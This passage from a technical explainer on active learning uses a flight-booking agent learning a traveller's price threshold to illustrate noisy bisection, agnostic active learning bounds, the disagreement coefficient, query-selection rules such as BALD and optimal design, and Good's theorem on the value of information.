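The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the most useful question is the one whose answer is least predictable, even though that answer is also the noisiest. At prices far from the threshold, answers are more reliable but reveal little, because p barely changes when the threshold moves. A question $150 away from the threshold carries 18% as much information as one at the threshold, and a question $500 away carries less than a five-thousandth as much.

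At the threshold itself, the information is 1/(4s²) per answer. The standard error after n answers is

2s/√n

which is $10 for s = $50 and n = 100. For random prices spread over a range R, the information averages 1/(Rs), provided the threshold isn't close to either end of the range. The standard error is then

√(Rs/n)

or about $23 with the same 100 answers. Both errors fall as 1/√n. The agent is back in the pollster's position.

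The remaining gain is a constant factor. Dividing one information figure by the other gives a saving in questions of

R/(4s)

or about 5 when s is $50. One way to see this is that only about 20 of 100 random prices land within $100 of her threshold, and the rest are nearly wasted. If she is more decisive, with s = $5, the saving is about 51, once enough random prices have landed near the threshold for the formula to hold. Asking about evenly spaced prices from a fixed list gives the same average information as random ones. The factor of two that choosing prices in advance was worth without noise has disappeared, so nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from adapting.

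The agent can't ask exactly at the threshold from the start because it doesn't yet know where the threshold is, but it doesn't need to be very close. A question $50 off still carries 79% of the maximum information, and one $100 off carries 42%. While the agent is hundreds of dollars away, the answers are almost noise-free, and four or five of them will usually bring it close enough. The exponential gain therefore lasts for the first few questions, until the error is down to about s, and after that the square-root law applies. For a standard error of $10, the agent needs about 100 questions plus a handful for the initial search, while random prices take about 512.

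An agent that keeps assuming a fixed 20% error rate will miss this change. Its measure of uncertainty falls by an average of 0.278 bits per answer even when the answers are fair coin flips, because the size of the update depends only on the error rate it assumes. After 36 answers, it would act as though it had found her threshold to within a dollar, when the best possible standard error is about $17.

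Frazier and colleagues fix this by having the agent stay at each price until the evidence is strong enough. The agent tracks the number of yeses minus noes and moves on only when the difference passes a limit that rises slowly with the number of answers. If the limit is set so that at most 20% of these decisions are wrong and s is $50, the agent needs roughly 44 answers at a price $50 from the threshold, 1,700 at $10 away, and 270,000 at $1 away.

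The error then falls exponentially in the number of different prices the agent tries, but the number of answers it collects at each price grows without limit. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the total number of answers. A simpler method called stochastic approximation achieves the full 1/√n rate. It raises the price after each yes and lowers it after each no, in shrinking steps. Frazier and colleagues still see a use for bisection, partly because it tracks where the threshold probably lies and partly because stochastic approximation can be slow if the step sizes are badly chosen.

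### What the agent assumes about the curve

The saving of 5 depends on the agent knowing that her answers follow a logistic curve. Castro and Nowak assume much less. They require only that the traveller is more likely to accept than refuse below her threshold, more likely to refuse above it, and that close to the threshold

|P(yes at x) − ½| is roughly proportional to |x − θ|^(κ−1)

The margin exponent κ describes how sharply her answers change. At κ = 1, her chance of saying yes jumps at the threshold, as it does when her error rate is fixed. At κ = 2, it crosses one half in a straight line, as the logistic curve does. Castro and Nowak consider this the most likely case in practice, because small random errors in the learner's observations smooth out a jump. At higher values, she is nearly indifferent over a wide range around the threshold.

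They measure the excess error, which shrinks faster than the distance in dollars. A threshold that is $10 off makes the worse prediction for 1% of surcharges, but for those surcharges the better prediction is right only slightly more often. In general, the excess error is proportional to the distance raised to the power κ. In the logistic example, even the best threshold mispredicts 6.8% of her answers. A standard error of $10 adds 0.05 percentage points to that on average, and one of $23 adds 0.25.

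Castro and Nowak prove that, for the worst curve with a given κ, the excess error can fall no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with passive questions and, when κ is above 1, no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with adaptive ones.

| κ | Her answers at the threshold | Excess error, adaptive | Excess error, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jump | Falls exponentially | n^(−1) |
| 1.5 | Change very steeply | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.75) |
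| 2 | Change steadily | n^(−1) | n^(−0.67) |
| 3 | Level off | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.6) |
| Very large | Stay almost level | Near n^(−0.5) | Near n^(−0.5) |

When κ = 2, cutting the excess error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many answers for an adaptive learner and 1,000 times as many for a passive one. The distance from the true threshold is the square root of the excess error, up to a constant factor, so it falls as n^(−1/2) for the adaptive learner and n^(−1/3) for the passive one. The adaptive rate matches the Fisher calculation. Because the passive rate is slower, the saving from adapting now grows with the precision the agent wants, whereas before it was fixed at 5.

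Suppose the agent wants to find the threshold to within w dollars. At prices about w away from the threshold, her chance of saying yes differs from one half by roughly w/(4s), and detecting a bias that small takes on the order of (4s/w)² answers. An adaptive agent can ask all of its questions near those prices. Random prices land that close to the threshold only about w/R of the time, so a passive agent needs about R/w times as many questions.

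If the agent knows the curve is logistic, it can learn from answers about prices $100 from the threshold, because the whole curve moves with the threshold. The useful window then stays about 4s wide even as the estimate improves, and the saving in questions stays at R/(4s). If the agent doesn't know the curve's shape, those distant answers can't pin down the crossing point, since the curve could bend anywhere in between. The useful window then narrows as the estimate improves, and random prices fall inside it less and less often.

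The parametric figure is correct if the logistic curve is. If it isn't, for example because the traveller wavers more above her threshold than below it, a passive agent that fits the curve to random prices can settle on the wrong threshold, and more data won't correct it. An agent that asks about prices near the crossing point relies much less on the shape of the curve further out. The factor of 5 doesn't include this benefit of adapting.

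Castro and Nowak also describe a method that reaches the adaptive rate to within a logarithmic factor by running the Burnashev-Zigangirov algorithm on a grid whose spacing shrinks as the number of questions grows. One of the grid prices might fall almost exactly on the threshold, where the answers are coin flips and the analysis fails. They therefore split the questions among three slightly shifted grids, at most one of which can have this problem, and accept a location where two of the results agree. They admit that this wastes about two thirds of the answers, and report that the basic algorithm appears to do very well without the extra grids.

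In the last row of the table, adapting gains almost nothing. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, discuss an extreme case with only one thing to ask about. Suppose an airline always charges $520 extra for the direct flight, and the traveller accepts at a rate of either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, where ε is small. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. For a difference of one percentage point, that means thousands of answers, and the agent has no better question to ask.

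Noise can also narrow the gap between easy and hard hypothesis classes. Without noise, thresholds take about log(1/ε) answers and intervals can take about 1/ε. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, study a broader version of Castro and Nowak's noise condition for any class with a finite VC dimension. They find that when the noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of answers, because settling the noisy cases takes more answers than finding the right region. Their learner repeats its questions but stops early on cases where the answers are close to even, since a mistake there adds little error. They also prove that, except at the extremes of the noise condition, the best active learner eventually needs fewer answers than the best passive one, whatever the class. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy caution that noise conditions like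 these generally require the best possible rule to be in the hypothesis class, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

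## When no hypothesis fits all the answers

Probabilistic bisection can work even when a traveller makes mistakes, because her answers still depend on one true threshold. But she may not have a single threshold. For example, she might pay up to $200 when travelling alone and up to $600 with her children. If the agent considers only single thresholds, none of its hypotheses fits all her answers, even though she would give the same answers if asked again.

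If the children come on one trip in five and surcharges are spread evenly up to $1,024, the best single threshold is $200. It is wrong about family trips with a surcharge between $200 and $600, which make up 7.8% of all trips, so η, the best-in-class error, is 7.8%. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting because the learner doesn't assume that any hypothesis is correct. The goal is only to get an error within ε of η.

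Her consistency helps the agent less than one might expect. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies passive learners in this situation, where every case has one fixed answer but the rule behind the answers may lie outside the class. The number of answers needed depends on the diameter K, the largest number of cases on which two hypotheses can disagree. If K is finite, about K^(1/3)/ε answers are enough, ignoring d and logarithmic factors, because the learner can memorise individual cases. If K is infinite, it needs on the order of 1/ε². By these formulas, memorising stops helping once K passes about 1/ε³, or a million cases for an ε of 1%. Real itineraries differ in date, airport, airline and departure time, so they soon pass that number. An agent that can't see what her answers depend on then needs about as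 many of them as if she answered inconsistently.

### One surprising answer

The selective sampling rule of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner is called CAL, after their initials. It skips every case on which all hypotheses in the version space agree. Each answer it requests permanently eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a different one.

Suppose an early fare has a $550 surcharge, the children are coming, and the traveller accepts. CAL eliminates every threshold below $550, including $200. The best threshold left is wrong about 28% of trips. The agent will never ask about a surcharge below $550 again, because all the remaining thresholds predict a yes there.

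Later answers can't reveal the problem either. Under CAL, the agent asks only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so every answer matches at least one of their predictions. The version space never becomes empty, so the agent never sees a contradiction. The first fare between $200 and $600 has a 20% chance of eliminating the best threshold. Over a thousand random fares, the chance of eliminating it rises to about 74%.

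In 2006, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active", which *Activized Learning* (2011) describes as the first real progress on the problem. A² eliminates a hypothesis only when the evidence against it is statistically convincing:

1. Draw random cases from the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree, and ask about all of them.
2. From the answers, calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on the error of each remaining hypothesis.
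3. Eliminate a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above some other hypothesis's upper bound.
4. Repeat with new cases from the smaller region.

With N hypotheses and m random answers, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts every measured error within

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,024 thresholds, 200 answers and δ = 5%, that is about 16 percentage points. A threshold is eliminated only if its measured error is about 33 points worse than the best one's. The yes to $550 changes each measured error by at most half a point, so it does no harm. At this stage, A² typically eliminates only the thresholds above about $694.

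The next 200 questions are all about surcharges below $694, which make up 68% of cases. The remaining thresholds give the same answer for every surcharge above that, so their errors can differ only within this region. An uncertainty of 16 points within the region is therefore only 11 points across all cases. A² gains over passive learning because the same number of answers measures the differences more precisely as the region shrinks.

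But the shrinking can stall. If the children come on 49% of trips instead of 20%, the $200 threshold has an error of 19.1% and the $600 threshold 19.9%. To tell which threshold is better, the agent has to find out whether she accepts slightly more or slightly less than half of the surcharges between $200 and $600. Because 49% is so close to half, the agent needs nearly 7,000 answers to be 95% confident.

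Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that the error of A² never falls significantly more slowly than that of a passive learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. Price and Zhou report that A² achieves an exponential gain, finding a threshold with about log(1/ε) answers, if ε is more than 16 times η. When η is 5%, ε must exceed 80%, so this second guarantee is useful only when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect.

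Keeping a list of every surviving hypothesis is also impractical for large classes. *Activized Learning* credits Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni with a much simpler method in 2007. For each new case, their learner finds the best-fitting hypothesis that predicts yes and the best-fitting one that predicts no. If one makes clearly more mistakes on the data so far, the learner records the other's prediction as the answer without asking. Otherwise, it asks for the answer. The method needs only an ordinary program for fitting hypotheses to data, run twice for each case.

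### The disagreement coefficient

CAL and A² both ask about cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, so their cost depends on how fast that region shrinks. Let h* be the best hypothesis, and let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that disagree with it on at most a fraction r of cases. DIS of a set is the region where at least two of its members disagree. The disagreement coefficient, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines compactly, is

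θ = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

The numerator is the chance that the remaining candidates disagree on a random case once the agent has narrowed them to those within r of the best. The supremum is the largest ratio over all r above ε.

For thresholds, suppose h* is $500. The thresholds within r of it run from 1,024r dollars below to 1,024r dollars above. Any two of these thresholds can disagree only on surcharges in that range, which contains a fraction 2r of all cases. Dividing by r gives θ = 2 for every r small enough that the range doesn't reach $0 or $1,024.

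For a departure window that takes up a fraction w of the day, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w, so it is 4 for a six-hour window and 96 for a 15-minute window. When r is below w, only the times near the two ends of the window are in dispute, because each end can move by r in either direction. When r is just above w, the set also includes short windows at any other time of day, so every time is in dispute. In the example with 1,000 equally common airports and at most one exception, θ is about 1,000 for a target error just below 0.1%, because all 1,000 airports are in dispute even though any two hypotheses differ on at most two.

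The coefficient leads directly to a question count for CAL when some hypothesis fits perfectly. To reduce its error from r to r/2, a learner needs about d/r random cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. CAL asks about a fraction of roughly θr of these, which is θd questions. Reaching ε takes log₂(1/ε) such halvings, for a total of about

θ · d · log(1/ε)

With θ = 2, this is the fast rate of binary search. With θ = 1/ε, it is no better than passive learning.

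The coefficient describes how many questions an agent needs if it asks about any disputed case, but an agent may be able to manage with fewer. Some disputed cases split the hypotheses evenly and others separate one from the rest, but CAL treats them alike. Price and Zhou's algorithm looks for questions that split the hypotheses well, in the agnostic setting too. Price and Zhou prove that if any method can get the error down to a constant multiple of η with m questions, theirs can do so with about m·log|H|.

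### Answers from a skewed sample

When some hypothesis fits perfectly, a single contradictory answer eliminates any other hypothesis, however the agent chose the question. In the agnostic setting, every hypothesis makes mistakes, so the agent has to compare their error rates. Its estimates of those rates can be wrong if they come from questions it chose because they looked informative.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 trips are with the children. The agent finds these family trips more puzzling and asks about all of them, but asks about only one in six of the others. Of its 333 questions, 60% concern family trips. The $200 threshold gets about 78 of the answers wrong and the $600 threshold gets about 52 wrong, so the agent chooses $600. Over all 1,000 trips, however, the $600 threshold is wrong on 31% and the $200 threshold on 7.8%. More questions chosen in the same way would only make the agent more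 confident in the wrong threshold.

Importance weighting corrects this. The agent decides at random whether to ask about each case, records the probability p that it would ask, and counts each answer 1/p times. After n cases, asked or not, the estimated error of a hypothesis is

(1/n) × Σ 1/pᵢ

where the sum runs over the answers that the hypothesis got wrong. The estimate is unbiased because a case with a mistake enters the sum with probability p and then counts 1/p times, which averages to one. In the example, the family trips count once and the others count six times. The $600 threshold's 52 mistakes become 312 and the $200 threshold still has 78, so the agent now chooses correctly.

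Weighting the answers adds variance. If the agent asked about one solo trip in 100, its estimate for the $600 threshold would depend on about three mistakes, each counted 100 times. One more or one fewer mistake would change the estimated error by 10 percentage points. If p is zero for some kind of trip, no weight can make up for the missing answers.

The probability p of asking for an answer should be high where the answer could affect the choice of hypothesis, and low elsewhere. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford set p according to how much the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ, and proved that the resulting learner never needs many more answers than a passive one. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) removes the need to keep a set of remaining hypotheses. Its learner compares the best-fitting hypothesis with the best-fitting one that predicts the opposite answer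 for the new case. The larger the gap between their weighted errors, the less likely the learner is to ask. An unlucky run of answers can mislead the learner for a while, but it never permanently discards the best hypothesis.

A² instead avoids the problem by drawing each round's questions at random from the disputed region. The remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions outside that region, so labels from there would not help choose between them.

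### The least that any agnostic learner needs

To measure the gain, we first need the cost of passive learning. A hypothesis with an error near η gets each random case wrong with probability η, so its mistakes have a variance of about η per answer. The standard error of its measured error rate is √(η/n), and reducing that to ε takes η/ε² answers. Having to choose among all the hypotheses in a class multiplies this by about d, giving a leading term of

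dη/ε²

plus a smaller term of about d/ε. The standard estimate of d/ε² from earlier is the case where η is large.

For a long time, nobody had proved that a passive learner could match this formula up to constants. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* gives a learner with the right dependence on n, but guarantees only that its error is at most 2.1η plus terms that shrink with more data. When η is 5%, the guarantee allows an excess error of 5.5 percentage points however many answers the learner gets. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner whose guarantee matches the known lower bounds up to constants for every fixed η, so active learning can be compared with the best passive method.

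The lower bound for active learning comes from cases where the agent knows what to ask but the answers are close to even. Suppose 10% of the traveller's trips go through Frankfurt, and she accepts the layover there either 45% or 55% of the time, depending on details the agent can't see. The agent already knows her answers for every other airport. The better prediction for Frankfurt is wrong on 4.5% of all trips and the other on 5.5%. To be 95% sure which prediction is better, the agent needs about 270 answers about Frankfurt. An active agent can get them with about 270 questions, while a passive agent needs about 2,700 answers because only one in ten is about Frankfurt.

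For a general η and ε, let the uncertain trips be a fraction 2η of the total. A wrong choice then costs ε when her acceptance rate is ε/(4η) away from one half. Detecting a bias that small takes on the order of η²/ε² answers. Matti Kääriäinen proved a lower bound of this form in 2006, using the same reduction to a nearly fair coin. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford later raised it to

dη²/ε²

The extra factor arises, for example, when the uncertain trips are divided among d airports, each with its own acceptance rate. An answer about Frankfurt then gives the agent no information about Madrid, so it has to ask about most of the airports separately.

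Active learning can save at most a factor of about 1/η in the worst case, based on the ratio of the two leading terms. The table shows both terms for d = 10, leaving out constants and smaller terms.

| Best-in-class error η | Excess error ε | Passive, dη/ε² | Active, dη²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 5,000 | 250 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 500,000 | 25,000 |

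At a fixed η, both columns follow the square-root law, so halving the excess error takes four times as many answers whether or not the agent chooses its questions. In the η = 5% rows, the active learner needs one-twentieth as many answers as the passive learner at every precision, whereas the advantage of binary search kept growing with precision.

The formulas also affect which hypothesis class the agent should use. A richer class usually has a smaller η and a larger d. If doubling d halves η, the passive leading term stays the same but the active one falls by half. So an agent that asks its own questions has more reason to consider complicated preferences. For this traveller, a little extra complexity is enough, since separate thresholds for solo and family trips reduce η to zero.

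These are worst-case figures, and a particular traveller's preferences can be much easier to learn. When the children come on 20% of trips, her answers are 80% predictable right above the $200 threshold and fully predictable below it. The agent can then narrow its search quickly even though η is 7.8%, because the misfit doesn't bring the important answers close to 50/50.

### A gain for every class

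The lower bound leaves open whether a learner can achieve dη²/ε² for every class. For about two decades, the general guarantees had an additional factor in the leading term, usually the disagreement coefficient:

θ · dη²/ε²

For thresholds, θ is 2, so the factor hardly matters. But agnostic learners of this kind can only narrow the candidates to within about η of the best one, and at that scale θ can be as large as 1/η. The product is then dη/ε², the same as for passive learning. In the example with 10 dimensions and an η of 5%, a θ of 20 raises the number of answers from 250 back to 5,000.

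*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the factor. For every class, the leading term in the optimal number of labels is smaller for active learning than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to η. Active learning therefore helps when no hypothesis fits, even for classes in which a few hypotheses can disagree on nearly every case.

The new idea is to separate the cases that make hypotheses hard to compare from the rest. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes this as adaptively isolating regions of high variance, and uses a similar strategy for passive learning. Its algorithm looks for two hypotheses that have nearly the same measured error but disagree on many cases, moves the cases on which they disagree into a separate region, and repeats this until no such pair is left outside. Each region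 can then get the amount of data its noise requires.

This can take fewer answers than asking about every disputed case. If two hypotheses disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so the fraction of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their errors, or about 2η if both are nearly the best. But the cases on which at least two good hypotheses disagree can cover everything, as they do in the airport example. If the difficult region contains about a fraction η of cases, the agent needs a precision of ε/η inside it, which takes about η²/ε² answers for each dimension.

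The theorem gives the leading term, which accounts for most of the answers needed when ε is small enough, but other terms remain. When η is zero, the leading term is zero, yet finding one exceptional airport still takes about 1/ε questions. Suppose that for a class like that, the other terms add as many answers as the passive learner's d/ε, which is 1,000 when d is 10 and ε is 1%. The active learner then needs 1,250 answers and the passive one 6,000, so the saving falls from a factor of 20 to about 5. In such classes, dη²/ε² is larger than d/ε only when ε is below η², which is 0.25% here.

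### One bound for everyone or a rate for each person

All of these bounds are uniform, meaning they give a number of answers that is enough for any traveller the class allows, so the hardest traveller determines the number. But an agent serves one traveller, whose preferences don't become harder to learn as it asks more questions. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues therefore ask how fast the error falls for each fixed situation in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024).

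Formally, both kinds of guarantee bound the expected error after n answers by C·R(cn), where R is the rate. In a uniform guarantee, the same constants C and c must work for every distribution of cases and answers. In a universal guarantee, the constants may depend on the distribution, but the method may not. In the departure-window example, the window can always be narrower than the agent has allowed for, so the uniform rate for intervals is 1/n. But any particular window has a fixed width, so the number of answers needed to find it affects only the constants, and the error then falls exponentially.

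Hanneke and colleagues prove that every class falls into exactly one of four categories, assuming some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. The passive rates in the table come from earlier work by Bousquet and others.

| Best active rate | Example | Best passive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily fast | Thresholds at whole numbers | Exponential, e^(−n) |
| Exponential, e^(−n) | Thresholds at any value, and intervals | 1/n |
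| Faster than 1/n, but possibly only just | Linear separators in two or more dimensions | 1/n |
| Arbitrarily slow | Every possible rule | Arbitrarily slow |

The first category follows from the definition, though it seems implausibly good. An agent looking for a whole-dollar threshold finds it after finitely many questions, and its error is then zero. Any rate can bound an error curve like that if the constants are large enough.

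The boundaries between the categories depend on whether certain trees of questions can continue forever. In a Littlestone tree, each node is one question, and every path of answers fits some hypothesis. If the traveller's threshold can be any amount of money, there is always another price between the highest she has accepted and the lowest she has refused, so the tree never ends. If the threshold must be a whole number of dollars, the tree eventually ends, and the class belongs in the first category.

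A star tree separates the second category from the third. Each of its nodes is a set of cases with proposed answers, and for each case, some hypothesis disagrees with the proposed answer to that case but agrees with all the others. The sets grow by one case at each level. For intervals, the growth must stop after the traveller accepts a departure time, because only the two ends of the window are then in doubt. For linear separators in the plane, it can continue forever, since a line can always cut off one more corner. The fourth category has a third kind of tree, in which the hypotheses can produce every combination of answers to ever larger sets of cases.

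Linear separators would move into the exponential category if the learner could ask about sets of cases. In an earlier paper, Hanneke and other colleagues let the learner ask any yes-or-no question about a set, such as whether it contains an airport the traveller would refuse. Every class in the third category then becomes exponentially learnable. Hanneke and colleagues prove that questions about single cases can't achieve this.

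You can't tell from a universal rate when the fast improvement begins, and for a narrow departure window it may begin late. The uniform bound is safer for planning how many questions to ask, but it may greatly overestimate the number needed.

Universal rates also exist for passive learning when no hypothesis fits. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), the excess error can shrink exponentially, slightly slower than exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. In the first three categories, a passive learner facing one fixed situation eventually improves faster than 1/√n, so even the square-root law is partly a worst-case result. However, the theory puts no common limit on how long the learner takes to reach the faster rate.

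## How the next query is chosen

An agent usually chooses its next question by scoring every available question and asking the one with the highest score. Scoring rules differ in what they measure, and an agent using the wrong rule can keep asking questions that teach it nothing.

### Why unpredictable answers can be worthless

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer the agent can least predict. Kirsch describes three versions in *Active Learning*. Least-confidence sampling picks the question whose most likely answer has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks the one with the smallest difference in probability between its two most likely answers. Entropy sampling picks the one whose probability distribution over answers has the highest entropy.

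For yes-or-no questions, all three rules choose the question closest to 50/50. With more possible answers, they can disagree. Suppose the agent could ask the traveller to choose from three flights with predicted chances of being chosen of 50%, 49% and 1%, or from three others with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling picks the first trio because its top two flights are only one point apart. The other two rules pick the second trio, which has an entropy of 1.57 bits, compared with 1.07 for the first.

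None of these rules distinguishes an answer that is uncertain because the agent knows too little from one that is uncertain because the traveller is choosing at random. Suppose the agent has narrowed her threshold to $290 or $510, each equally likely. Query A asks whether she prefers the first of two identical flights, so she says yes half the time. Query B asks whether she would pay $400. With the scale of $50 used earlier, she says yes with probability 0.9 if her threshold is $510 and 0.1 if it is $290.

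| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if her threshold is $510 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of yes if her threshold is $290 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of yes overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left if the agent knew her threshold | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

An agent that looks only at the uncertainty of the answer is initially indifferent between A and B. If it asks B first and she says yes, it becomes 90% confident in $510 and predicts a yes to B with probability 0.82. The answer to B now has only 0.68 bits of uncertainty, while the answer to A still has a full bit. The agent therefore keeps asking A forever and learns nothing, although asking B again would have provided another 0.21 bits of information.

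### Information gain

Information gain, which is Lindley's measure of an experiment, avoids this trap because it is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form:

information gain = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

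The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. Houlsby and colleagues call their rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours questions on which the hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions.

The rearranged BALD formula also takes much less computation because it needs only the agent's current beliefs. Lindley's form requires the agent to work out what it would believe after every possible answer to every possible question, which means 20,000 updates for 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

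When answers have no noise, or the same noise for every question, the second term is constant. Information gain and answer uncertainty then lead to the same question, so greedy halving and probabilistic bisection can use either. The difference matters when some questions get noisier answers than others, as they usually do when people are answering.

Query by committee is an older way to look for disagreement. The agent draws several hypotheses that fit the answers so far, has each one vote on the answer to every question, and asks the question with the most even vote. But the vote ignores how probable each hypothesis makes its answer. Two hypotheses that give yes a 51% and a 49% chance split the vote just as they would at 99% and 1%, although the expected information from the question is about 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second.

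Houlsby and colleagues tested the rules on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and entropy sampling and committee votes both did poorly. On many of their real datasets, entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which suggests that those datasets contained little noise. Across the classification experiments, every other method needed more answers on average than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance possible with the whole pool. The closest method needed a median of only 1.4 more, but it took much more computation and had access to the test cases. BALD sometimes chose the first few points badly because the model had little data, so the researchers suggest choosing those at random.

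All of these scores depend on the agent's hypothesis class. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) considers BALD and a version-space rule for choosing which moral comparisons to put to people, and warns that a mismatch between the class and a person's preferences can make active learning less effective. The agent can choose questions with one model and later fit a richer one to the answers, but it still won't have asked the questions that scored poorly under the first model.

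### Several unknowns at once

Suppose the traveller cares about both layovers and departure times, and the agent has to learn how much weight she gives to each. The Fisher information in an answer is then a matrix, and the agent's uncertainty about the two weights forms an ellipse. An answer can shrink the ellipse in one direction and leave it unchanged in another, so the agent needs a way to compare the ellipses that different questions would produce. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* lists three criteria from optimal design, a field of statistics. D-optimality minimises the volume of the ellipse, A-optimality minimises the average variance, and E-optimality minimises the variance in the most uncertain direction.

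These criteria can select different questions. Say the variance is 4 for the layover weight and 1 for the departure weight, and the errors in the two are unrelated. A layover question would reduce the first variance to 3, and a departure question would reduce the second to 0.5. D-optimality minimizes the product of the variances, which would be 3 after the layover question and 2 after the departure question, so it selects the departure question. A-optimality minimizes their sum, which would be 4 after the layover question and 4.5 after the departure question, so it selects the layover question. E-optimality also selects the layover question, because it minimizes the largest variance, which would be 3 instead of 4.

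For choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the D-optimal score of a comparison has a simple formula:

log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx)

Here p is the predicted chance that she prefers the first flight, x lists the differences between the two flights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the agent's estimate of how much more she values one flight than the other. For two identical flights, x is zero, so the score is zero even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum. An agent using D-optimality therefore would not choose Query A.

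Scoring questions this way also avoids repetition. If the layover variance is 4, an evenly balanced choice between flights that differ by one unit of layover scores log 2, or 0.69. The traveler's answer reduces the variance to 2, so the same question would then score only 0.41, and a question about departure times may score higher.

A-optimality depends on the units. Measuring departure times in minutes instead of hours divides the variance of their weight by 3,600, which can change the choice of question. D-optimality doesn't have this problem, but under it, halving the variance of one weight counts as much as halving the variance of any other. With either criterion, the agent can end up asking questions about a weight that has no effect on anything it will book.

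### What a decision needs

Suppose the agent has only one booking to make, and the direct flight costs $300 extra. The traveller answers without noise, and her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,024. Her expected threshold is $512, so without asking, the agent would book the direct flight and expect her to gain $212.

The expected value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before it decides:

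EVOI = Σ P(answer) · max over actions of E(utility, given the answer) − max over actions of E(utility)

| Question | Information gain | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $300? | 0.87 bits | $44 |
| Would you pay $512? | 1 bit | $22 |
| Would you pay $650? | 0.95 bits | $0 |

The $512 question gives the most information, but the $300 question is worth twice as much because it settles whether her threshold is above $300. The $650 question gives 0.95 bits but has no value here, because the agent books the direct flight whichever answer it hears. Even if she says no, her threshold averages $325, which is still above $300.

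Trying to learn everything can also lead an agent to choose worse actions. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) describe a shop that can display any number of products to a customer, who picks her favourite. The best display contains every product, so the shop doesn't need to learn her preferences to choose it. But a shop that chose displays to learn her whole ranking would remove her favourite to find her second choice, then keep experimenting to find her third.

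But the agent doesn't always know which decisions it will face. Houlsby and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer information gain, along with the computation needed to work out how every possible answer would affect every decision. If the agent expects many bookings with surcharges spread evenly over the whole range, the $512 question becomes the most valuable first question. Other rules fall between maximizing information gain and choosing questions for their effect on decisions. Expected error reduction, which Kirsch describes, picks the question that is expected to leave the fewest mistakes across a pool of cases. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of BALD that counts only information about the parameters of interest.

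### Good's theorem

The $650 question has no value for this booking, but it does no harm. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an ideal Bayesian agent's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the answer will change the decision. Others had reached similar results before him. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with a proof in 1954. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a version in Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

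The proof compares two quantities. If the agent acts now, it has to choose one action for every possible answer, so its expected utility is

max over actions of Σ P(answer) · E(utility, given the answer)

If it asks first, it can choose a different action for each answer:

Σ P(answer) · max over actions of E(utility, given the answer)

After any answer, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without asking, so its best action given that answer is at least as good. This also holds on average across the answers. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules. Picking the best rules for each state separately raises at least as much income as applying any single set of rules to the whole country.

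The theorem is about what the agent can expect before it asks. A particular answer can still mislead it into a worse choice.

It also assumes, among other things, that asking takes no time, money or effort and doesn't change what the actions are worth. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel is better off not learning who did it. Similarly, an agent arranging a surprise trip to Lisbon shouldn't ask the traveller whether she would like to go there.

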